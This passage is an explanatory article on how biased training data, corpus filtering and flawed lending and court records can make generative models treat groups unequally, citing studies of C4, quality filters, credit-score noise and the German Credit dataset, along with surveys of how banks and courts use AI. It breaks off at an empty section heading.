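# Biased training data in generative models and its effects on lending and legal decisions

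## What is training-data bias, and where do banks and courts use generative models?

Training-data bias is a systematic flaw in the text or records a model learns from, which leads the model to treat some groups of people worse than others or describe them less accurately. A generative model is trained to produce new text, images or records that resemble its training data. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are generative models that produce text. Because they imitate what people have written and decided, they can also imitate people's prejudices.

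Training-data bias matters more in lending and law than in most fields. A refused mortgage or a longer sentence does serious harm, many countries forbid basing either on race or sex, and both fields keep long written records that developers can use for training. Most of the evidence comes from controlled tests, in which researchers give a model invented or altered files and compare its answers. Evidence about decisions on real borrowers and litigants is scarce, and the size of a gap in a test doesn't show how many people have been harmed.

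### The stages of training

The first and largest stage is pre-training, for which developers gather a body of text called a corpus. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual contents as web pages, books, forums such as Reddit and Quora, and government documents, including the US statutes against discrimination in lending. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The standard penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token.

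Suppose that in some corpus the words "the nurse went to" are followed by "her station" nine times in ten and by "his station" once. The model's average penalty is lowest when it gives "her" a probability of 0.9, whether or not that proportion is true of nurses or fair to them. Developers affect this proportion through the sources they collect, the way they extract text from web pages and PDFs, and the documents they remove with quality filters, which are rules or small models for judging whether a document is good enough to keep.

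After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. People write sample answers and rate the model's attempts, and the developer trains the model to produce the kinds of answers raters prefer. This dataset is far smaller than the pre-training corpus and consists of the raters' judgments and the guidelines they work under.

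A bank, a court or a software vendor may then add fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, such as loan files or judgments. Because the dataset is smaller, the choice of documents matters a great deal. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, lists a Bulgarian tool that can draft judicial acts. It is built around a model trained on anonymised court decisions that judges selected. That selection largely determines which kinds of ruling the model learns as normal.

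The documents that a user gives a finished model can trigger associations it learned in training, even though they are not training data and do not change its parameters. A name or a neighbourhood is often a proxy, which is permitted information that reveals a protected characteristic (a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids basing a decision). Bowen and colleagues point out that customer-service chatbots and automated financial advisers routinely receive names and neighbourhoods.

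### Four faults in the data

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the datasets that researchers use to test models for bias and finds that these datasets are themselves biased. It sorts their biases into four types: representativeness, annotation bias, stereotype leakage and differential metric bias. Biases in training data can be sorted in a similar way, which is useful because different types need different fixes.

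Some groups are missing from the training data. People who borrow from relatives or savings clubs don't appear in a bank's files, so a model fine-tuned on those files has no examples of how they repay. Similarly, a tenant who gives up a dispute because they can't afford a lawyer never appears in a published judgment, so a model trained on judgments learns from disputes that someone could afford to take to court.

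Training data can also contain prejudiced text. Someone in a forum thread may write that the residents of one district never pay their debts, or a judge in an old case may have treated a woman's testimony as suspect because she is a woman. The data includes these groups, perhaps abundantly, but collecting more text of the same kind makes the bias worse.

A subtler problem arises when developers treat past unfair decisions as correct answers. Suppose a bank's loan officers rejected Black applicants they would have approved if the applicants had been white. If the bank fine-tunes a model to match those decisions, training penalises the model whenever it is fairer than the officers were. Similarly, if judges gave one ethnic group longer sentences for the same offence, a model that accurately predicts those sentences will reproduce the difference. High accuracy doesn't show that either model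 is fair, because it is measured against the biased decisions.

Finally, a measurement may be less accurate for some groups than for others. A credit score based on two years of sparse records predicts repayment less accurately than one based on twenty years of full records, even when the two scores are equal. Arrest records have a similar problem in criminal law. They reflect how heavily police patrol an area as well as how often people offend, so two people who offend equally often can have very different records if their neighborhoods are policed differently.

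### Discrimination and how to measure it

A flaw in training data can produce either of the two forms of discrimination that lawyers distinguish, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a lender quotes a higher interest rate or a judge sets higher bail because the person is Black. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. For example, a lender might refuse every mortgage below a certain sum. If cheap houses are mostly in districts where one ethnic group lives, the rule excludes that group more than others, and it has a disparate impact unless the lender has a good enough reason for it.

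The simplest measures compare approval rates. If a lender approves 80 of 100 applicants in one group and 60 of 100 in another, the gap is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 60/80, or 0.75. It helps to have both figures because rates of 25% and 5% also differ by 20 points, but their ratio is 0.20, meaning the second group is approved only a fifth as often.

Other measures compare error rates: how often the lender refuses people who would have repaid, and how often it approves people who go on to default. Equal approval rates can conflict with equal error rates. Suppose that 80 of the 100 applicants in group A would repay, and 60 of the 100 in group B. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people, so it would make no errors in either group and its approval rates would be 80% and 60%. To bring both approval rates to 70%, it would have to refuse 10 of group A's 80 good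 borrowers (12.5%) and approve 10 of the 40 people in group B who would default (25%), which would make the error rates unequal.

The same holds for lenders without perfect foresight. Let *p* be the share of a group who would repay, *t* the share of those borrowers whom the lender approves, and *f* the share of the rest whom it approves. The group's approval rate is *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap between their approval rates equals (*t* − *f*) multiplied by the difference in *p*. With *t* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.2, groups A and B get approval rates of 76% and 62%. The gap closes only if both groups would repay equally often, or if *t* equals *f*, which means the lender's decisions are no better than chance. Better data does not remove this conflict, although it may show that the groups differ less than faulty records suggest.

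A paired test avoids this difficulty. The researcher submits the same case twice, changing only a protected characteristic or its proxy, and compares the answers. Since everything else in the file is identical, there is no legitimate reason for *p* to differ, and a consistent gap must come from the model's response to the change. Paired tests are therefore good for detecting disparate treatment but poor for measuring disparate impact, which depends on who really applies and what their files contain.

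### What banks do with generative models

Lenders do not normally let a language model decide loans alone. Conventional credit scores come from predictive rather than generative models. A predictive model takes a fixed list of facts, such as missed payments and debt relative to income, and estimates the probability that the borrower will default. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), two Bank of England researchers, write in their draft *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that language models are not standard as standalone credit-risk models and typically do worse than established predictive models on data in tables. Bowen and colleagues, who tested language models on mortgage applications, also did not expect lenders to use off-the-shelf models for underwriting, which means deciding whether to lend and at what price.

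Language models suit the tasks surrounding a lending decision, such as reading pay slips and tax returns, drafting a loan officer's memo to the credit committee, writing the letter that tells an applicant why the bank refused, and answering customers. The best recent figures on adoption come from a survey published in October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI, and generative AI made up 56% of all the systems they reported. Two years earlier, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most generative tools are built, accounted for 17% of uses. The two categories are not identical, but that difference is unlikely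 to explain such a large rise.

The 86% needs careful interpretation because the regulators warned that respondents and scope had changed between surveys. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* shows how much the sample matters. A government survey in early 2025 found that 21% of finance and real-estate firms used AI, compared with about 75% in the regulators' 2024 survey. Larger firms adopt AI sooner, so a survey that reaches more small firms will find less AI use.

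DIGIT's figures on autonomy cover the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire. Four in five had deployed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, and the same share used agents to support human decisions. Only 2% had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement. Sixteen percent used automated customer communication, or 34% counting plans for the coming year. For sensitive steps such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, the figure was at most 9%, including plans. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the UK regulators' AI Consortium, a forum of public bodies and firms, was due to examine credit assessment among its high-stakes "edge cases".

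Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of the same survey, adds that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their vendors' systems and that 81% relied mainly on the vendors' assurances. These figures are self-reported, and only about a hundred firms answered every question. Still, a lender that depends on its vendor's assurances has little hope of checking the training data for missing groups or prejudiced text, and can do little more than test the model's output.

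### What courts do with them

Courts also do not, as standard practice, let a language model decide cases alone. CEPEJ's register of digital court tools, most of them European, held 176 entries by June 2026, 51 of them added in 2025. Of the new tools, 33 offer decision support, which covers summarising texts, extracting facts from applications and calculating scales for sentences or compensation. CEPEJ notes a shift towards language models for legal research and drafting, and had received no reports of fully automated decisions without human supervision. It adds that countries have no systematic way to collect data on how these tools affect outcomes, so the register does not show how often judges follow them.

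For the United States there is a survey of federal judges by a team at Northwestern University. As Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) explains, the team drew 502 judges at random and received 112 replies in December 2025. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) gives the details:

| Use of AI in judicial work | Share of responding judges |
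|---|---|
| Any listed tool, at least rarely | 61.6% |
| Daily or weekly | about 22% |
| Legal research | 30% |
| Document review | 15.5% |
| Summarising text or audio | 7.3% |
| To "inform decisions" | 4.5% |
| Drafting orders, opinions or other filed documents | 1.8% |
| To "make decisions" | 1.8% |

In a sample this small, 1.8% is about two judges, and the margin of error for the overall results is roughly nine percentage points either way. Judges may also under-report a habit their colleagues disapprove of, and some did not know what their staff were doing. Practice has probably changed since then. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes federal judges exploring generative tools for jury instructions, procedural histories and questions to ask at hearings.

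Brazil has gone further. Queiroz (2026), in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*, reports that a manual from Rio de Janeiro's school for judges lets AI assist at practically every stage of preparing a ruling, from the first analysis of the file to the drafting of the judgment. Courts must log this use internally but don't have to tell the parties. Motta (2026), in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, cites data from the National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, showing that only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose when they use AI.

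### How a draft can sway a decision

Judges who use these tools generally stress that a person checks the result. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a civil judge in São Paulo, built his team's workflow around AI to cope with the volume of cases. He told Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, that the team did not delegate blindly and always checked everything. Checking works best on errors that a reader can look up. One judge in the Northwestern survey recalled a clerk's experiment in which AI cited 11 cases, 10 of them fake, which anyone could discover by searching for them. But even errors that can be looked up get through. Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, blamed a flawed opinion on an intern's use of generative AI and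 then banned the technology in his chambers.

Bias in a summary is harder to catch than a factual error, because every sentence in a slanted summary can be true. A model condensing a forty-page loan file might mention that an applicant went eight months without work but omit that she was on maternity leave. Summarising two similar assaults, it might write that one defendant "attacked" someone and the other "was involved in an altercation". The loan officer or judge still makes the decision, and may decide properly on the facts in front of them. To notice the slant, they would have to reread the whole file, which is the work the summary was meant to save, or see a summary of a matching case with a different name on it, which happens only in a paired test.

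In lending, a language model's output could also influence a decision without a person reading it. Tripathy and Buckmann describe proposals for hybrid systems in which a language model extracts facts from free text and passes them to a conventional credit model. The loan officer would see only a score, and Tripathy and Buckmann warn that the language model's bias may carry through into the credit decision.

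## Whose writing is missing from the text that models learn from?

People who borrow from savings clubs don't appear in a bank's files, but some of them write about it online. Suppose a shopkeeper in Manila has a website with a page explaining, in English with some Tagalog, how her savings club lent her money after a bank refused. A language model can learn from that page only if a crawler fetches it and it passes several checks, most of them automatic. Developers typically drop pages that seem to be in the wrong language, contain forbidden words, score poorly on a quality filter, or duplicate other pages. These steps remove a lot of useless text, but they also remove some people's writing more than others'.

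The best-known evidence concerns C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a dataset Google researchers made from an April 2019 snapshot of the web, and the quality filter OpenAI built for GPT-3 in 2020. Both are old, but researchers could examine C4 and rebuild the filter, which they can't do with most commercial successors.

### The crawl and the language check

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives web pages, supplies much of the text in pre-training corpora. Its crawler can't fetch everything, so it gives priority to sites with high harmonic centrality, which are those that many other sites lead to through short chains of links. It is therefore less likely to collect a shopkeeper's site that few others link to. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, simulated a crawler that could collect only 10% of the pages in a sample. Choosing sites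 by centrality instead of at random roughly halved the number of top-level domains (endings such as .com or .ph) among the collected pages.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated where C4's pages came from by looking up the country where 175,000 of them were hosted. US servers hosted 51.3%. For every 1,000 US pages there were 34 from India, one from the Philippines and fewer than one each from Pakistan and Nigeria, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites rent servers abroad, so these figures probably exaggerate the gap, but renting is unlikely to explain all of it.

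Next, a small classifier estimates the probability that a page is in English, and developers drop pages below some threshold. C4's developers required 0.99, while some later ones used 0.5 or 0.65. To find out whom such checks exclude, *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about me" or "about us" page. The study extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations from these pages, then ran four language checks and six quality filters on another page from each site. One of the language checks, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from an East Asian site as one from a Northern European site. Asian sites scored lowest on all four checks even after the study accounted for topic.

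Sometimes the classifiers mistook names of people, products and places for foreign words. Other pages did mix languages, as the Manila page does. The true losses may be larger, because the researchers first dropped every page that one of the checks gave a probability below 0.5 of being in English.

### The blocklist

C4's developers also removed every document containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. One commenter's swearing could therefore get the shopkeeper's whole page removed. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that skipped this step and found that the blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. That was less than 8% of the documents, but they held about a fifth of the text, presumably because a long document has more chances to include a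 listed word.

The researchers used a classifier to assign each document to the variety of English it most resembled, because they considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to guess each author's race. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned, compared with 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned.

Much of the lost text was not obscene. When the researchers sorted 100,000 removed documents into clusters by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual clusters. Other clusters dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The blocklist includes the word "sex", so the rule removes any page that quotes the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, and any judgment in a sex-discrimination case. But the blocklist also caught much of what it was meant to catch. In a sample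 of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", only 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual.

Filters can remove text about a group as well as text by its members. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran the same list and three other filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters flagged. That percentage doesn't apply to the web as a whole, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

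### The quality filter

OpenAI built GPT-3's quality filter by training a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages. The more closely a page resembled the first group, the more likely it was to stay in the training data. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high-school newspapers. School newspapers make a good test because they are all one genre, but their writers live in very different places.

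In a regression on 968 schools, school newspapers from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. Doubling local home values was associated with a one-percentage-point rise in the average score, as was a 14-point increase in the urban share of the population. But the effects add up, and a school in an entirely rural county would be expected to score about 12 points below one in an entirely urban county if it also had a quarter as many pupils, local home values a quarter as high and a graduate share 34 points lower. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

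Subject and style made a larger difference. Among opinion articles, a piece wholly about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and words such as "I" and "you" lowered the score by about five points. A news report on savings clubs would therefore probably outscore the shopkeeper's account of using one. Gururangan and colleagues also found no significant difference in scores between articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and articles from those they rated unreliable.

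Lucy and colleagues ran this same copy of the filter on their websites, removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. Each occupation would have lost about 10% of its pages if the filter had affected them all equally, but home inspectors lost 33% and estate agents lost 24%. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pages, news correspondents kept 38% of theirs. Training data filtered this way would contain far more writing by people who report on the housing market than by people who inspect and sell houses.

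Some results don't fit the idea that filters favour the powerful. Pages by individuals survived more often than pages by organisations under nearly every filter, and a country's scores had no significant relationship with its GDP. Occupational prestige had only a small relationship with the quality scores. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted mentions of people listed in Wikidata, an online database, before and after filtering. A filter trained on Wikipedia removed a larger share of the mentions of Western men (15.1%) than of Western women (12.7%), whereas the C4 blocklist removed a larger share of the mentions of Western women (4.2%) than of Western men (2.3%).

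### Duplicates

Developers remove duplicates because the web is repetitive. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that one drop-down menu of month names appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which introduces a corpus of European Portuguese, describes MinHash as the standard method for removing duplicates at scale. MinHash reduces each document to a short fingerprint of the phrases in it, and documents with similar fingerprints count as near-copies.

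The shopkeeper's page should survive deduplication because it is original. Writing that many people reuse with small changes, such as a petition or a template letter to a landlord, could shrink to a single copy. This is only a guess about whose writing is lost, since Dodge, Gururangan, Lucy and their colleagues did not measure how deduplication affects particular groups.

### African American Language in newer corpora

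C4 has many successors, and Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, measured how much African American Language they contain. This is the variety of English that many African Americans speak, with its own grammatical rules. For example, a speaker may say "he running" for "he is running". The researchers applied the classifier that Dodge and colleagues had used to 12 open corpora, some of them only in samples. These are some of the results:

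| Corpus | Documents classed as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational pages only) | 0.0009% |

The two C4 rows show that the blocklist cut the number of these documents from about 447,000 to 281,000, a loss of 37%, which is close to the earlier estimate of 42%. But even without the blocklist, only about one document in 900 fell into this class. Most of the shortage therefore comes from what people publish on the web, what the crawler fetches, the other filters, or the classifier's mistakes.

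The remaining text often poorly reflects how people speak. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the documents. They thought 51% of the C4 texts in which they found features of African American Language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Many of these looked machine-made, and others were company social media posts imitating the dialect. The readers also judged that about a quarter of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but this figure deserves little weight because their ratings on that question agreed no better than chance.

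Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters, including some that developers of recent open corpora used or considered. They took documents from RedPajama-v2 that scored at least 0.8 for African American Language and an equal number that scored at least 0.8 for White-aligned English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to keep the White-aligned documents.

### How far to trust the classifier

All these dialect figures depend on a classifier that other researchers built from 60 million tweets and US census data. It learned which words are typical of tweets from areas where different ethnic groups live, and it gives each text a probability for each of four varieties of English. It makes serious errors on web pages because they differ from tweets. The native speakers found features of African American Language in 45% of the C4 documents that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 for that variety, but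 in only 23% of those that scored above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or names of rap artists. The annotators also found Hawaiian Creole that the classifier had put in the same class.

This weakens the test of 16 filters. Its documents all came from the range above 0.8, where at most 31% of the C4 texts had real features of the dialect, so some filters may have been rejecting keyword lists. The documents classed as African American Language were also shorter on average, and Gururangan and colleagues found that shorter articles get lower scores. Transcripts of recorded conversations with African American speakers were a cleaner source, and 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep them than song lyrics or tweets. But that experiment had no matching White-aligned transcripts, so it can't show whether the filters treat the two dialects equally.

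The blocklist result has stronger support. A separate program that looks for grammatical features, such as the missing "is" in "he running", found every feature less often in the text after the blocklist was applied than before. The exact figure of 42% is still uncertain because nobody knows how many of the documents it is based on were really in African American English.

Dialect is also a poor guide to identity. Many Black Americans write mainstream English online, so a corpus with almost no African American Language may still contain a lot of writing by Black authors. Postcodes are an imperfect alternative because they describe a neighbourhood and give little information about the individual writer. People also seldom state their race on an "about me" page, which is partly why Lucy and colleagues chose not to study race or gender.

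### Is "quality" neutral?

Developers have good reasons to filter. Common Crawl is full of repeated privacy policies, stray computer code, pornography and hate speech, and a model trained on such text learns to produce it. C4 kept about 11% of the English text in its snapshot. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that filters modelled on those behind RefinedWeb kept 13% of a test pool. Even the crude C4 blocklist helped somewhat, as the native speakers found inappropriate and stereotyped texts more common in the version without it. Some people also don't want their writing in a training corpus.

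Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is unavoidable, but they object that developers present it as a neutral clean-up when it expresses a language ideology, an often unspoken belief that some ways of writing are better than others. Ostendorff defines quality more modestly, as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pre-training, where useful means leading to good results on benchmarks. This definition still contains a value judgment, but a less visible one. If the benchmarks contain hardly any African American Language, as Deas and colleagues expect, a developer could discard every page of it and see no drop in the scores.

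Quality filters also don't reliably remove abuse. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, the Wikipedia-trained filter left in about nine in ten of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful. Strict filtering may also be less necessary than developers assume. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found pre-training "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text, though its comparison of filters used a very small pool of text. Only training experiments can show whether looser or different filters would make a model less biased.

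### What developers use now

The main steps are still in use. *CORTEX* (2026) compares several pipelines and lists language identification and deduplication in FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC, three large open corpora. The definition of quality has changed most. DCLM's classifier learned from answers to instructions and from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, where people ask for simple explanations. FineWeb-Edu's learned from a language model's ratings of how educational a page is. *Olmo 3* (2025) divides its web text into 24 topics, each with 20 quality tiers, so its developers can adjust the mixture without ranking sports pages against legal ones. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, filters its web pages more leniently, using a DCLM-derived classifier with a very low threshold.

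Findings about GPT-3's filter don't necessarily apply to newer filters. Ostendorff scored the same websites with several current classifiers and found that they were biased in different directions. DCLM's median score was 0.29 for non-English sites and 0.0005 for English ones, while Nemotron-CC's quality classifier favoured English sites by 0.49 to 0.37. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering still removes minority dialects, but it bases this largely on the older studies.

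### Why outsiders can't check commercial corpora

All of this research depended on access to the training data or to details of how it was made. Dodge and colleagues had C4 with and without its blocklist, Gururangan and colleagues had a description detailed enough to replicate, and Deas and colleagues had the corpora themselves. They could not study the corpora behind GPT-4o or Llama 3 because the developers haven't released them.

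Descriptions of filtering are also scarce. In a survey of 55 technical reports that goes up to 2024, Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering for harmful content in those for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, among others. The newer *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but its account of this filtering gives no word list, classifier or threshold that another team could test.

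Open corpora are only a partial substitute for a company's own corpus, because outsiders can't tell how similar the two are. Researchers can also test the finished model, but its answers reflect post-training as well as the corpus. If those answers contain little about savings clubs, researchers can't tell whether the crawler missed the shopkeeper's page, a filter removed it, or training on it had no effect.

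## What is wrong with the lending and court records used to build and test models?

When a bank refuses a loan, its file on the applicant ends with the refusal and doesn't show whether she would have repaid. Lending and court records are full of gaps like this because the institutions that keep the records also make the decisions, and a decision often determines what anyone can observe afterwards. Developers use these records to fine-tune and test models, so a fault in the records can make a model biased or hide the bias it already has.

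### Nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 80 in each group would repay it. The loan officers are stricter with group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay if approved (unknown to the bank) | 80 | 80 |
| Approved | 80 | 40 |
| Approved and repaid | 72 | 38 |
| Repayment rate among approved applicants | 90% | 95% |
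| Share of good borrowers approved (unknown to the bank) | 90% | 47.5% |

The bank turned away 42 good borrowers from group B and only 8 from group A, but its records can't show this. The two easy ways to train a model on those records are both bad. Counting every refusal as a bad loan makes group B's repayment rate look like 38% against group A's 72%, so the model learns the officers' strictness as if it were a fact about borrowers. Dropping the refused applicants leaves 40 unusually strong applicants from group B and no examples of people like the other 60.

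The missing outcomes also make tests less reliable. A lender can compare approval rates without knowing who would have repaid, but comparing error rates only among accepted applicants misses any disparity among the rejected (*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, 2026). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on credit-lending algorithms in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

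Because lenders don't observe whether rejected applicants would have defaulted, the default rate among all applicants can be very uncertain. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000. Of those borrowers, 169 defaulted. If none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, the default rate among all applicants would be 1.7%. If all of them would have, it would be 61%. Statistical methods can narrow this range only with further assumptions, and the paper concludes that the bank's data can't determine how large the correction should be. It also reports two mistakes in how earlier researchers had prepared the data, including a loan-duration variable with different categories in the accepted and rejected files, but neither mistake changed the paper's conclusions.

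LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender, has published files on both accepted and rejected applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled 390,644 of its applications from 2012, of which only 53,367 led to a loan with a known outcome. None of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660 got a loan, and neither did any of the 23,097 whose scores were missing. So for just over half the applicants, the data contains no borrower with a comparable score from whom to estimate repayment. The two files also record different things under similar headings. The rejected file gives the amount an applicant asked for, while the accepted file gives the amount after any reduction by LendingClub's credit department. A model trained on both could learn to recognise rejected applicants partly from this difference in how the amounts were recorded.

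### Thin files make noisier scores

Even when outcomes are known, a lender may have little information to base a prediction on. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how this affects US mortgage applicants, using credit reports from 2009 to 2017 for a sample of 50 million people. They filled in the missing outcomes for rejected applicants by tracking those applicants' other debts. An applicant counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying.

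They then checked how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had separated defaulters from everyone else. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who did not default had a better score than a randomly chosen defaulter. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

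A badly designed scoring formula could cause such a gap, so Blattner and Nelson built their own models from as many as 219 credit-report variables. They tried training a separate model for each group and reweighting the data so that both groups counted equally, but neither change made much difference. The main problem was the information in the credit files. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less informative for people with a serious past default, which minority applicants were more likely to have. Differences in the length of the file, past defaults and the mix of accounts explained about half the gap. The other half was concentrated among people with no recorded default and may partly reflect less stable incomes.

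Noise hurts good borrowers because a careful lender gives a noisy score less weight. In the simplest version of Blattner and Nelson's lending model, the lender estimates an applicant's risk as *μ* + *w*(*s* − *μ*). Here *μ* is the average risk of similar applicants, *s* is the risk the score indicates, and *w* is 1/(1 + *v*), where *v* is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of true risk. Suppose *v* is 1 for non-minority applicants, so *w* is 0.5. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. If true risk varies equally in both groups, that raises *v* to 4.84 and cuts *w* to 0.17. When an applicant's score is better than average, the lender would count half of that advantage for a non-minority applicant and about a sixth of it for a minority applicant.

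Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally precise scores would shrink the gap in approval rates by up to half. The estimate comes from a simulation, and they had to infer minority status from names and addresses. The finding that better models barely help is more direct, and it matters for generative models too, because a language model that reads the same thin file can't recover the missing information. Thin files also tend to stay thin, because people who can't get credit have little chance to build a record of repaying it.

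### What public mortgage records omit

Researchers who study real lending decisions often start with HMDA data, the public records of US mortgage applications that lenders must supply under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The records include applicants' race, sex and income, and the lender's decision, but not whether borrowers repaid. In *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019), the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, listed what it planned to remove from the public version to protect privacy. The most important omission is the credit score. The public version also lacks the property's address, the dates of the application and decision, and the result from the lender's automated underwriting software. It gives loan amounts only in $10,000 bands, and groups ages and many debt-to-income ratios into ranges.

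Public lending data can show that a lender refused a Black applicant and approved a white applicant with the same income and loan size, but not that the Black applicant's credit score was 80 points lower. A model fine-tuned to predict these decisions without credit scores may use race or neighbourhood as a substitute, and learn a racial gap even from lenders who treated applicants with equal scores equally.

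*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, used confidential data. Minority applicants tended to have significantly lower credit scores and higher debts relative to their property's value. Observable risk factors explained most of the disparity in refusals, leaving a gap of one or two percentage points. At least some of that gap came from risk factors that the researchers couldn't observe directly. This is good evidence that the raw gap in HMDA data greatly overstates how often lenders treat equally qualified applicants differently. But adjusting for credit scores does not remove the noise in them, so some of the explained gap may still come from poor information about minority applicants.

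### The errors in German Credit

Detailed loan files are hard to obtain, so researchers reuse a few small public datasets. One of the most popular, German Credit, describes 1,000 loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. The bank had approved all 1,000 borrowers, so the data has the missing-outcome problem too. Bad loans make up 300 of the 1,000, a far higher share than in the bank's actual lending, because the dataset's compilers oversampled them.

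In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping reported that the standard version of the German Credit dataset had serious errors in its code table, the key to what each number means. The worst error is in a variable that combines sex with marital status. Single men share a code with women who are or have been married, according to the corrected release, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), but the standard key assigns each code to only one sex. Nobody can tell the sex of a borrower with the shared code. Yet *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in fairness research, found that many papers still extracted sex from this variable years after the correction. When such a paper compares "men" with "women", at least one of the groups includes both sexes.

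The key also reverses the codes for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of a German bank's borrowers in the 1970s appear to be German. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* points out that this mistake doesn't affect numerical results, because a conventional model uses only the codes and would make the same predictions if someone swapped the labels. A language model, however, processes the labels as words, which it already associates with other things.

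### How the errors can reach a language model

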